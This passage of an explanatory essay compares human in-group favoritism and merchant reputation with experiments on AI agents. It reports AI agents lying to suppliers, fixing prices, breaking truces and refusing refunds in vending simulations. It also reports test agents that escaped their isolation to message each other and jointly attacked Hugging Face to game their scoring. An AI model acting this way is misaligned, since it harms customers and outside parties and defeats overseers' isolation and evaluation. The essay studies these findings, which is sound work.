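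This looks more like distrust than ill will. The cooperative option pays more on average only if the partner is more than 50 percent likely to choose it too, and participants predicted that 81 percent of insiders would, but only 67 percent of outsiders. Still, an outsider who cooperated would have ended up with nothing if distrust kept the partner from doing the same. Imagawa and colleagues say that the lower figure for outsiders may be a chance result, since earlier studies rarely found one and they could not fully control an online experiment. They also asked for the predictions after the choices, so participants may have adjusted their predictions to justify what they had chosen.

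Harm to outsiders can show more clearly when groups are in conflict. In experiments where helping one's own group could hurt another, people who generally cared about others favored insiders only if this did not harm the outsiders, while more selfish people favored insiders either way.

Favoritism also appears outside Japanese universities. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people cooperate more with compatriots. According to *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism*, they did so to a significant degree in 39 of the 42 countries, and neither the rule of law nor effective government predicted where favoritism was stronger. This fits poorly with the idea that people rely on insiders mainly because they lack good courts, although a small game among strangers may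 be a poor guide to where a merchant sends his goods.

Individuals vary a good deal around these averages. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* reanalyzed the same kind of data, from 18,411 people in 42 societies. About 48 percent cooperated more with compatriots, but 32 percent cooperated more with foreigners and strangers, and 20 percent did not discriminate.

*Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* reports an experiment in which people favored insiders in every country. Meeting an insider rather than an outsider multiplied the odds of a generous choice by 4.57, so a person who is generous to outsiders half the time would be generous to insiders about 82 percent of the time. Generous people discriminated more than selfish people, which makes sense because someone who gives nothing to anyone cannot favor insiders.

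Some real groups show no overall favoritism. *Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups* studied a mentoring programme in which 68 percent of participants treated people from their own center and another center the same way in a prisoner's dilemma. Another 16 percent favored their own center, and 16 percent favored the other.

### Whom bystanders protect

A trader risks more by cheating an outsider if his own group will punish him for it. Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr studied this kind of punishment in a 2006 paper on indigenous groups in Papua New Guinea. In their game, one person could treat another unfairly, and a bystander who had lost nothing could pay to punish the unfair player. The three players sometimes came from the same group and sometimes did not.

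Bystanders protected victims from their own group much more than victims from another, whichever group the offender belonged to. They were therefore willing to punish a member of their own group, but mainly for wronging another member. Offenders expected leniency from a bystander of their own group, and people broke the norm more often when the bystander belonged to their group.

This is the closest experimental parallel to a group-bounded reputation. The bystanders learned what had happened, so the victim's group affected how much they minded rather than what they knew. But the experiment concerned unfairness between people who had made no agreement, and bystanders might treat a broken promise more severely.

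### Markets and fairness to strangers

Weber claimed that capitalism led people to apply a single standard to kin and strangers. Henrich and colleagues (2010) provide some evidence on whether people more involved in markets are fairer to strangers in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*. They ran three games with 2,148 people in 15 populations, ranging from the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania who bought none of their food, to workers in Accra, Ghana, who bought all of it. The stake was a day's local wage.

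One game was the dictator game, and another was the ultimatum game, in which the second player could reject an offer and leave both players with nothing. The third game added a bystander who could pay to punish the person dividing the money. With a stake of $100, punishment cost the bystander $10 and the divider $30. A divider who kept everything would still have $70 after being punished, more than the $50 from an equal split. Fear of punishment therefore cannot by itself explain why anyone shared equally in that game.

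People in communities that bought more of their food made fairer offers in all three games. Where the share of calories bought was 20 percentage points higher, offers were roughly 2 to 3.4 points higher. Average offers in the dictator game ranged from 26 to 47 percent of the stake, and market exposure accounted for about half of the variation between populations. Followers of Islam or Christianity also tended to offer more, but Henrich and colleagues treat that result cautiously because 89 percent of the participants followed one of the two.

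People in larger communities were more willing to punish. For the game with a bystander, the model predicts that the most common response would be to tolerate any offer in a community of 50 and to punish anything less than an equal split in a community of 5,000. Henrich and colleagues suggest that gossip keeps order in small communities and that larger ones need other forms of punishment.

The link between markets and fairness does not show that trade makes people fair. Fair-minded people may find it easier to attract trading partners, and two populations in Papua New Guinea made fairly high offers despite little market exposure. The study supports the idea that people in market societies treat unknown partners more fairly. It does not test whether they treat known outsiders as well as insiders, because the recipients were anonymous.

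### Athens taxi drivers

Taxi rides allow researchers to measure deception in a real market. For *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2011), Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues sent three men to taxi stands in Athens in July 2010 to take the same route in quick succession. One gave his destination in Greek. Another also said, in Greek, that he did not know the city, and the third said both things in English. Each carried a hidden satellite tracker, which showed how far the taxi had gone and therefore what the fare should have been.

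The working paper covers the first 174 rides.

| Passenger | Distance above the shortest of the three rides | Fare above the cheapest of the three rides | Overcharged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| Greek from elsewhere | 8% | 9% | 9% |
| Foreigner | 8% | 19% | 19% |

Drivers billed too much for the distance driven on 19 rides. This overcharging added €4.30 on average, about a third of a typical fare of €12.14. The driver invented a surcharge in twelve cases, used the night rate by day in six, and left the meter off in one.

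The full study covered 348 taxi rides. Most drivers were honest, but Balafoutas (2013), in *Don't get taken for a ride*, reports that drivers overcharged about one foreigner in five and about 5 percent of other passengers. Detours were also about twice as long for foreigners and Greeks from elsewhere as for locals. The published article, *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), finds that a passenger's ignorance of the fare rules raised the chance of a false bill by about 15 percentage points, while apparent wealth had no effect.

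The pattern suggests that drivers exploited passengers' ignorance more than their foreignness. Fares follow the same rules throughout Greece, so a Greek from another city could spot a false bill but not a detour. Drivers took him on detours like a foreigner's but billed him much more like a local. If they had been favoring fellow Greeks, they would also have taken the foreigner on longer detours than the Greek. Balafoutas and colleagues also doubt that drivers were thinking about complaints to the authorities, since a foreigner would find it harder than a Greek to report either kind of fraud.

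Repeat business could hardly have protected even locals from being cheated. Athens had about 14,000 taxis, so a passenger who took one at random every day would get any given taxi about once in 38 years. But locals knew the route and the price, so they could object on the spot. Outsiders are less likely to know these things, so a driver can cheat them more often without disliking them.

Drivers also cheated Greeks who had less reason to object. In *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter later studied passengers whose employers were paying. According to Quartz, Greek-speaking researchers took 400 rides and always said they did not know the city. On half of the rides, they also asked for a receipt and mentioned that their employer would reimburse them. Drivers were 17 percent more likely to overcharge these passengers, whose fares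 were 7 percent higher. The drivers did this by adding false charges, not by taking longer routes.

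## Experiments on whether AI agents favor other AIs over humans

If AI agents regard other AIs as insiders and humans as outsiders, they should favor AIs when they divide something between the two. Researchers can test this by putting agents into minimal groups like Tajfel's and telling them that one of the groups is human. Wang, Gu and colleagues did this in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (January 2026) with 64 agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

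### Thirteen ways to divide points

Each agent chose one of 13 columns in a table, and that column set how many points two other participants gained or lost. Column 7 treated both alike, and lower columns favored the first participant. In one version of the table, column 1 gave the first participant 19 points and took 14 from the second, column 3 gave 11 and took 10, and column 7 took 2 from each. For each point an insider gained in that version, an outsider lost about half a point. In two other versions, the outsider lost one point in one and two points in the other.

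When both recipients came from the same group, the agents chose a column close to 7 on average, whether that group was their own or the other one. The table below gives their average choice when one recipient was an insider and the other an outsider.

| Outsider's loss for each point an insider gains | Other group is also AI | Other group is said to be human | Agents doubt that it is human |
|---|---|---|---|
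| 2 | 4.67 | 6.73 | 6.02 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 6.72 | 2.88 |
| ½ | 2.84 | 6.95 | 2.22 |

Agents favored insiders over another group of AIs in every version, and most strongly where this harmed the outsider least. They treated outsiders they believed to be human as well as they treated insiders, but when they doubted that the outsiders were human, they favored insiders again. Someone can plant this doubt deliberately, although Wang and colleagues tested safeguards that brought the average choice back to about 7.

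Wang and colleagues think that models learn a general habit of favoring their own side from human writing, and separately learn a norm of consideration for humans that restrains it. On this account, the norm works only when the agent believes it is dealing with a person. An AI agent that negotiates by text often cannot confirm that the other party is human. Medieval lenders had a similar problem with debtors who lied about their home town.

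The doubting agents had stopped believing that there were any humans in the other group, so they treated it as they had treated a rival group of AIs. They were probably not siding with AIs against humans. Each agent also played a pupil at a boarding school, so it may not have thought of itself as an AI when it heard that the other group was human.

The agents may also have favored insiders out of self-interest, hoping that insiders would favor them in return. An agent gained nothing from its own choice, but according to the instructions, its final outcome depended on how others divided points. Yamagishi explains the same behavior in people this way.

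### What happens when giving has a cost

Wang's agents lost nothing by being generous, because they had no points of their own to give up. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (October 2026), Chen tested how much this matters, using fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 small societies.

A typical society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between one insider and one outsider and kept a log of what it had given and received. Chen then gave every agent separate decisions that differed in only one respect, such as whether it could see the group names or the log. She measured favoritism as the points given to the insider minus those given to the outsider, so a split of 8 and 2 counts as 6.

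When agents had to give away all ten points, a group name alone produced a median favoritism of about 6 points among the twelve OpenAI models that responded strongly to it. When agents could keep points for themselves, the median fell to about 2. GPT-5.6 Terra's favoritism, for example, fell from 9.6 to 2.3.

Part of the effect came from the wording of the task. The instructions for the version in which the model could not keep points included the sentence "you receive nothing either way". With that sentence, GPT-4.1 mini gave all ten points to one side in more than half of its decisions. Without it, the share fell to 25 percent. When the model could keep points, it never gave all ten to one side. It kept about four and divided the rest almost evenly.

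Chen's results cast doubt on the size of the favoritism that Wang and colleagues found. Chen tested the same model, GPT-4o mini, and its response to a group name fell from 2.7 points to 1.5 when giving came at its own expense. The tasks differ because Wang's agents could take points away from outsiders, but Wang's agents, like Chen's in the 2.7-point condition, could favor their own side at no expense to themselves.

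Chen's result also weakens the reassuring half of Wang's experiment, where agents gave up nothing by treating humans fairly. It is an open question whether GPT-4o mini would still treat humans as well as insiders if fairness lowered its own score. A trader tempted to cheat an outsider always faces that tradeoff.

### Copying the group

Chen compared agents that could see the log of the ten rounds with agents that saw only the group names. When agents could not keep points, the log usually added little favoritism, because they already gave most of the points to insiders based on the names alone. When agents could keep points, the log added about 3.5 to 8 points of favoritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the name added 2.3 points and the log added 7.8, for a total of about 10, so after ten rounds it was giving nearly everything to the insider.

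The effect grew with the number of rounds an agent had seen, up to a limit that varied by model. It also extended to newcomers with no record, as long as they had a group name.

An agent might favor insiders after ten rounds because it has become attached to them, or because it is copying what it saw. To find out which, Chen replaced the real logs with scripted ones. In one script each group favored itself, in another everyone split points evenly, and in a third the agent's own group favored the other side. She hid the group names in these tests, so the agents had to recognize individuals from the log.

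Under the even script, favoritism was between 0 and 1.6 points for every model. Under the third script, every model favored the outsider. Agents attached to their group would have kept favoring insiders, so copying explains the results better.

In another script, each group favored its own members, but the insider had always been stingy to the agent and the outsider had always been generous. The 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest, including GPT-4o mini, still gave more to the insider.

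The table shows favoritism in points for seven of the models. Negative numbers mean the agent gave more to the outsider. Agents could keep points in every column except the first.

| Model | Name only, giving is free | Name only, giving has a cost | Added by the real log | Script: groups favor themselves | Script: own group favors the other | Script: stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
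| GPT-4o mini | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 5.7 | −5.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 6.0 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 9.0 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.6 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.2 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.7 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both split points evenly in live play, with Astra giving each side five in 590 of 592 replies. But Astra's even splits depended on what it saw others do. Every copy began with an even split, so each saw only even splits and kept making them. When the script showed groups favoring themselves, Astra favored insiders by 5.6 points. This preference was 5.0 points when Astra saw only others' choices and 0.2 points when it saw only past choices presented as its own.

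Opus 5.5 mostly refused to copy favoritism toward its own side, but it copied generosity toward the other side and rewarded a generous outsider. A population of Astra agents could therefore turn partisan after watching a few partisan agents, but a population of Opus agents probably would not.

These findings depend somewhat on how Chen worded the task. A plain-prose version removed the history effect on GPT-4.1 mini, and Chen claims the effect holds under any wording only for the nine stronger models. Three Claude models are also too few to say much about how models from different companies compare.

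### When an insider cheats

Chen also ran a scenario in which an insider was caught cheating. 14 of the 15 OpenAI models gave the cheat none of their points, and with 14 of the 15, nearly every agent gave up a point to disavow him publicly. They still treated the rest of the group as before. GPT-4.1, o3 and several smaller models were more lenient toward a cheat from their own group than one from the other group.

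The agents followed the group here too. When the other insiders excused the cheat, the share of agents willing to pay to disavow him fell to 44 percent on GPT-4.1, 42 percent on GPT-4o and 8 percent on o3. Such agents are a weak foundation for multilateral punishment, because they mind an offense only while the others seem to. The Maghribi boycott depended on other people's reactions in the same way.

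Punishment by the group could also repair trust. In another scenario, two insiders targeted an agent for five rounds while the rest of its group went along. Fifteen rounds later, GPT-5.6 Terra favored the other insiders by 2.3 points if nobody had made amends, 6.1 if the culprits had apologized, 6.9 if they had returned the points, and 9.3 if the rest of the group had publicly reprimanded them.

Chen did not vary whether a cheat's victims were insiders or outsiders, as a test of group-bounded reputation requires. Her groups also contain no humans, so her results show how AIs treat AIs with a different badge. If agents copy each other's treatment of humans in the same way, a population that starts out either treating people fairly or exploiting them will tend to continue. Wang's experiment gives some reason for caution about this extrapolation, since GPT-4o mini treated humans by a different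 rule from the one it applied to rival AIs.

### A preference for machine-written text

An AI can disadvantage people without detecting that it is dealing with them. In *AI–AI bias* (July 2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues asked five models released in 2023 and 2024 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) to choose between two descriptions of the same thing, one written by a person and one by a model. The descriptions covered 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and each model received every pair twice, in opposite orders.

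Laurito and colleagues also asked human research assistants to choose, because the AI-written text might simply be better. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89 percent of the time, and the humans chose them 36 percent of the time. With GPT-4 text, the gap was smaller for papers (78 percent against 61) and films (70 against 58). There was almost no gap for film summaries by GPT-3.5, which the models chose 56 percent of the time and the humans 57 percent.

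Only 13 human assistants took part, six for each kind of text, so the human figures are rough. Still, the gap on products is too large for the small sample to explain easily. If two sellers offered these models the same goods, and one wrote his own advertisement while the other used GPT-4, the first would make about 11 of every 100 sales.

This is exclusion, since the seller loses business but nobody deceives him. It also divides people by whether they use AI to write. Laurito and colleagues call the price of a good model a "gate tax" that people will have to pay to avoid discrimination. Unlike the Italian merchants whom the Maghribis avoided, a person can join the favored group by paying for a subscription.

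Whether this counts as a bias toward AIs depends partly on how bias is defined. In a reply to critics, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (September 2025) accept that the models may be reacting to a familiar style rather than the writer's identity. They argue that the harm to humans is the same either way, because the style of an advertisement is poor evidence of the quality of the goods.

The models do not seem to have favored their own text. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalyzed 21,828 of the choices to test for such a preference. On average, a model chose its own text 1.9 percentage points more often than its general taste and the text's general appeal would predict, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A preference of 5 points would almost certainly have been detected. If writing style defines the in-group here, all five models belong to the same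 one.

Other work suggests that AI evaluators' judgments can depend on which model wrote the text. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (October 2026) finds that evaluators prefer these applications regardless of the candidate's quality. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) point out in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* that employers increasingly use models to screen applicants, while applicants use them to write their applications.

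Labels can also push judgments toward humans. In *The human-authorship halo* (October 2025), people and AI models compared the literary style of passages, sometimes with the human and AI author labels swapped. Both favored passages labeled as human-written. The label shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3.

The models in these studies thus preferred machine-written prose when they did not know who wrote it, but preferred human prose when they were told. This fits Wang's finding that an explicit belief about humanity changes how a model behaves. But models do not defer to humans on every subject. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (February 2026) asked models how much they would trust a human expert or an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, from estimating air traffic to recommending music, and found no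 consistent preference.

### Whose word a model accepts

An outsider who has been cheated needs insiders to believe him. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (September 2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, measured how much twelve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, defer to others' opinions. Each model answered questions with a single correct answer after seeing seven participants agree on a wrong one.

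Without labels, the models dropped their own answer for the wrong one 13.3 percent of the time. This rate rose to 17.4 percent when the seven participants were labeled as AI assistants. When they were labeled as human, it was 11.8 percent, which was not significantly different from the rate without labels. The models therefore gave extra weight to AIs but did not discount humans. They did discount outsiders from an arbitrary group such as "Group Green", whom they followed only 4.2 percent of the time.

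Soffer and colleagues suggest that training rewards deference to people, which would make humans unusual outsiders. They also consider that the models may simply have assumed the unlabeled participants were human.

Soffer and colleagues added an eighth participant who gave the correct answer. Averaged over three kinds of group, the models followed seven wrong insiders 21.4 percent of the time when an outsider was right, compared with 16.7 percent when nobody contradicted the insiders. This is discouraging for an outsider with a true complaint, because the outsider's correct answer made the models more likely to side with the group. The effect was weakest when the outsider was human.

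Asking the models to reason step by step roughly halved how often they followed a wrong majority and removed most of the differences between groups. Many current models reason this way before they act, so the tendency may matter less in practice than the other figures suggest. But a question with a single right answer is easier to reason about than a dispute over who broke a contract.

### Trust games with humans and AIs

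In *Social Priors* (October 2026), Kumar, Eilender and Anderson had models play the sender in a trust game. They gave each model $10 to send, tripled whatever it sent, and described the other player as a person, a regular user of AI assistants, or an AI agent.

They also changed what the models believed about people by training copies of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on thousands of invented articles, reports and forum threads about how people use AI. One copy's documents described users as mostly wanting to help others, and another's described them as mostly wanting to exploit others. The two sets of documents covered the same tasks and differed only in the users' motives.

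The copy that had read about exploitative users expected less money back from every kind of partner than the other copy did. It also sent less to people and to users of AI assistants, but the two copies differed less in what they sent to AI agents.

A good record did not always remove the suspicion. After reading about ten earlier exchanges in which the partner had been generous, the suspicious copy sent $7.30 to a person but only $3.70 to a user of AI assistants. The trusting copy sent about $8.60 to both. An honest user thus lost business because of what the model had read about other users, much as an honest Pisan in Florence could lose his goods over another Pisan's debt. Unlike the Pisan, the user had no town that could settle the matter.

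The suspicious copy sent an average of 8 cents to a person whose record showed they had returned little. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the person's decision with a random device that had the same record of returns, the copy sent $7.19. In both cases, the money the copy did not get back went to another participant. The expected loss was the same, so the copy was responding to the person's choice to keep the money.

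The partners in the record had dealt with others, not with the model itself, so a model that refused them took part in a kind of multilateral punishment. The trusting copy was more forgiving and sent such a person $4.30.

The suspicion also appeared outside the game. The copy trained on documents about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78 percent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 percent for the other copies. The model's stated beliefs shifted even when the hostile documents made up only 1 percent of its training text. Most of the results held for a second open-weight model, OLMo 3.1 32B, but the comparison with the device held only in part, since both OLMo copies sent it a good deal of money.

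These were deliberate changes to mid-sized models, so they show that a model can learn to distrust humans more than AIs, but not that commercial models do. The models also played only as the sender, who can exclude the other player but not exploit them. To test whether a model would exploit a human, an experimenter would have to make it the second player and compare how much it returns to a human and to an AI.

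Experiments that pit people against AIs usually do not compare how an AI treats humans with how it treats other AIs. In *Playing Against the Machine* (March 2026), 234 people played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, either against a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 or against one another, and some could talk to their partner. GPT-5.2 never played another AI, so the experiment cannot show whether it favors AIs over humans.

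People may favor their own kind too. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (November 2026), all the players were people, but the screen labeled some of them as AI. The experimenters predicted that the others would offer these players less, choose them less often as partners and keep more of the winnings from any deal with them. They also compared an AI that played for itself with one that played for a person. Most AI agents in trade are likely to act for people for some time, so an AI that cheats what it takes to be a fellow AI may be taking money from a human.

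## AI agents that cooperate at other people's expense

When two shops let AI agents set their prices, both shops earn more if neither agent undercuts the other, but their customers pay higher prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether agents would avoid undercutting each other without anyone suggesting it.

### Higher prices without an agreement

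In the experiment, two simulated firms competed, and a separate language model set each firm's prices. After every period, each model received both firms' prices and its own firm's sales. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention cooperating or avoiding price wars. Neither model was told that its rival was a computer, and the two could not exchange messages.

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), GPT-4 set prices for firms in 21 runs of 300 periods under each of two sets of instructions. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level under both. When the instructions repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, the firms earned nearly as much as a single monopolist would have. Prices rose less when the instructions mentioned that a lower price could bring more sales. *Sticky Collusion* (2026), a follow-up, used the same market,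 where the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is $1.93, so customers would pay 31 percent more under a monopoly.

Fish and colleagues found that the instructions that led to higher prices also led to more concern about price wars in the models' written reasoning. To test whether this concern raised prices, they rewound a run, replaced the model's latest reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another run, and let it continue. The model then charged substantially more. The prices also fit a pattern in which each model responds to a rival's price cut by lowering its own prices for several periods, then gradually raises them again.

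This is bilateral punishment, in which each firm fears only its rival's reaction and nobody else needs to hear about a price cut. The models were not showing loyalty to other AIs, since they did not know they were playing against one.

The customers, who are the outsiders here, get worse terms, but nobody lies to them or breaks a promise, so this is exclusion, much like the high prices of a guild with a monopoly. Competition law forbids sellers from agreeing on prices even if they deceive nobody, but these models never made an agreement. Fish and colleagues note that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and a large Chinese second-hand marketplace have recently begun to use generative AI in pricing.

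High prices are harder to maintain with more sellers. Suppose n sellers charge the same high price and share the customers equally, and customers always buy from the cheapest. A seller who undercuts the others by a cent takes almost the whole market's profit once, and the price war that follows leaves everybody with nothing. Keeping to the high price earns 1/n of that profit every period, which is worth 1/(n(1−δ)) today at a discount factor of δ. Keeping to it therefore pays if

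δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is about 0.67 for three sellers, 0.75 for four and 0.8 for five. Language models followed this pattern in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026). Prices rose by 36 percent with three patient sellers, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five, and impatient sellers priced competitively.

The same experiments paired a language model with a Q-learning agent, an older kind of program that learns prices by trial and error, and the two did not reach sustained collusion within 1,000 periods. Fish and colleagues, however, report that their result held when the firms used different pricing agents, and also with the newer GPT-5.2, so the outcome probably depends on which agents are mixed. Sellers can also hurt customers by dividing the market instead of matching prices, as language models selling several goods did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024).

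### Cartels and broken truces in a simulated business

*Vending-Bench 2*, from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending-machine business for a year and try to end with as much money as possible. In the multi-agent version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at one location and can email each other. The customers are simulated, so no person loses money, and a model that suspects this may behave differently than it would in a real business.

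In a test published in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that they wrote under human names and knew their rivals were AIs, but not which ones. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. TechCrunch, as quoted by Reece (2026), reports that Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others had agreed.

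Opus sold no water the next day. It accused Sol of manipulation but decided not to report it because it reasoned that Sol had competed, not committed fraud. When Opus matched the price of $2.14, Sol asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify Opus, but management never intervened.

Sol risked little by undercutting the other models. Suppose 90 customers a day buy from the cheapest machine. If all three models charge $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and makes $19.50. If Sol drops to $2.14, it sells all 90 and makes $57.60, which is $38.10 more. If the others then match its price, each model makes $19.20 a day, so Sol would take 127 days to lose what it gained in one. If they had cut their prices to $1.50 instead, Sol would have lost that gain in two days.

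The models are also far from expert traders. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the single-player version, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, averages about $15,500. The models' behavior is therefore weak evidence of what would be profitable for a skilled cheater.

The table compares Opus 5 with three newer models that played four arena games in September 2026. It draws on Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and, for truces and total refunds, on TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

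| Model | Conduct toward rival AIs | Conduct toward suppliers and customers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games; broke 11 truces | Invented competing quotes; paid $8.54 in refunds over six games |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Rejected collusion about 30 times | Invented past prices; refused refunds |
| GPT-6 Sol | Did not collude | Lied about a quote; kept goods it had not paid for |
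| Grok 4.7 | Did not collude, but lied to rivals | Lied about quotes; hid duplicate shipments; refused most refunds |

Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

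Opus 5 cheated everyone it dealt with, including the AIs in its own cartels, which is evidence against the idea that AIs are loyal to each other. Earlier Claude models behaved similarly. Futurism reports that one agreed with its rivals to fix the price of water at $3, but also steered rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied it. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 planned to control a rival's supplies by making him depend on it for stock.

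Opus 5.5 refused to fix prices with other AIs but lied to suppliers, which looks more like a double standard. But lying to suppliers saved it money, which is a simpler explanation than favoring AIs. Refusing to join a cartel also protects customers, and the test didn't compare how it treated AI and human suppliers.

### What the agents wrote to each other

Anecdotes from a few games may be unrepresentative. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) classified 2,583 emails that 13 models sent one another over 20 simulated years in the Arena. They counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, a threat, manipulation, or a proposal to coordinate prices or divide customers.

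About 12.6 percent of the emails, or roughly 325, met this definition. False claims accounted for about 65 percent of those and collusion for about 21 percent. These emails went only to other AIs, so the models gave each other false information about three times as often as they tried to collude.

Many of the false claims may have been mistakes. Li and colleagues could read summaries of the sender's reasoning for 218 misaligned emails, and these confirmed a bad intention in only 33 cases, mostly collusion. They confirmed no bad intention for any of the 131 false claims among the 218 emails. However, 69 emails that had looked innocent came from agents whose reasoning showed that they knew they were misrepresenting something.

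Li and colleagues also checked whether models behaved differently toward models from the same company. The odds of a misaligned email were 1.12 times as high between such pairs, a difference that could easily be chance. When GPT-5.6 Terra classified the emails instead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the odds were 1.71 times as high, which was probably not chance. Neither result suggests that models are more honest with models from the same company. But the measure combines lies with invitations to collude, so a higher rate could mean that these pairs deceive each other more or conspire more.

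The strongest pattern was retaliation in kind. An agent's odds of sending a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high if any of its partner's last five emails had been misaligned, so a 10 percent chance would become about 15.5 percent. Arena emails reach only the named recipient, so a victim could warn others only by writing to them one at a time, as the Maghribis did. Li and colleagues measured how agents treated a partner who had wronged them, but not whether third parties shunned that partner.

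The odds of an email being misaligned also fell by about 10 percent every 30 days over the year. Repeated dealing might explain this, but so might agents losing interest in their rivals.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

AI agents cooperated much more strongly outside trade. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of an unintended flaw. While looking for a way to pass anyway, they discovered that they could leave messages for each other.

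METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research. It found that about 1,200 agents communicated in this way, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly because they hoped to learn how the test was scored. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined it.

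The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest case so far of AIs helping one another while knowingly wronging an outsider, though it broke no promise because Hugging Face had made no bargain with the agents. METR found that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group find a way to pass, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious, and a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* asked for its name so that people could honor it.

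Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Fear for their reputation doesn't explain this well, because others would have no later chance to shun an agent near the end of its run. Recruiters did urge volunteers to keep their commitments, so the agents had some notion of reputation. But the recruiters also looked for agents that were unlikely to pass anyway and so risked little by volunteering.

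Suppose an agent has a 5 percent chance of passing, and giving up that chance would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. The group would gain three passes on average and lose 0.05. An agent that cares how many in the group pass will volunteer, while one that cares only about its own score will need a reward or a threat to do so.

Several OpenAI models took part, although a single internal one accounted for most of the activity. A shared goal therefore explains the cooperation better than the models being identical does, but shared training may have produced both the goal and the readiness to help. METR's account of the models' motives is tentative because it could not question the internal model and relied on AI systems it calls "often-unreliable" to read most of the transcripts.

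### Why copies of one model can do without reputation

Medieval merchants needed letters, fines and boycotts to discourage cheating because each man wanted money for himself. Copies of one AI model can avoid this problem if they all have the same goal and it does not matter to them which copy achieves it. No copy then gains by cheating another, so they do not need to check each other's past conduct. The shared goal gives a copy reason to help the others even when it is about to shut down, whereas the threat of a boycott does not deter a merchant on his last voyage.

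Copies of an AI agent that want different things may still cooperate because they think alike. In the 100-yen prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two givers get 200 yen each and two keepers get 100 each. If one gives and the other keeps, the keeper gets 300 and the giver gets nothing. Let q be the chance that the other player makes the same choice as you. Giving then earns 200q on average, and keeping earns 100q + 300(1−q), so giving is better if q is above 0.75. An exact copy in the same position would have a q close to 1.

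Philosophers disagree about whether a rational player should follow this reasoning. The opposing argument is that your choice does not cause your copy's choice, and you end up with 100 yen more by keeping your money whatever the copy does. It is unclear which argument current models would follow with real money at stake.

Agents that are copies of each other don't share a goal if each one works for a different firm. *Sticky Collusion* suggests that being copies may then do little to help them cooperate. Five pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents set prices for 30 periods and kept notes on what happened. Three of the pairs came to collude, which the experimenters defined as both firms charging between about $1.70 and $2.32.

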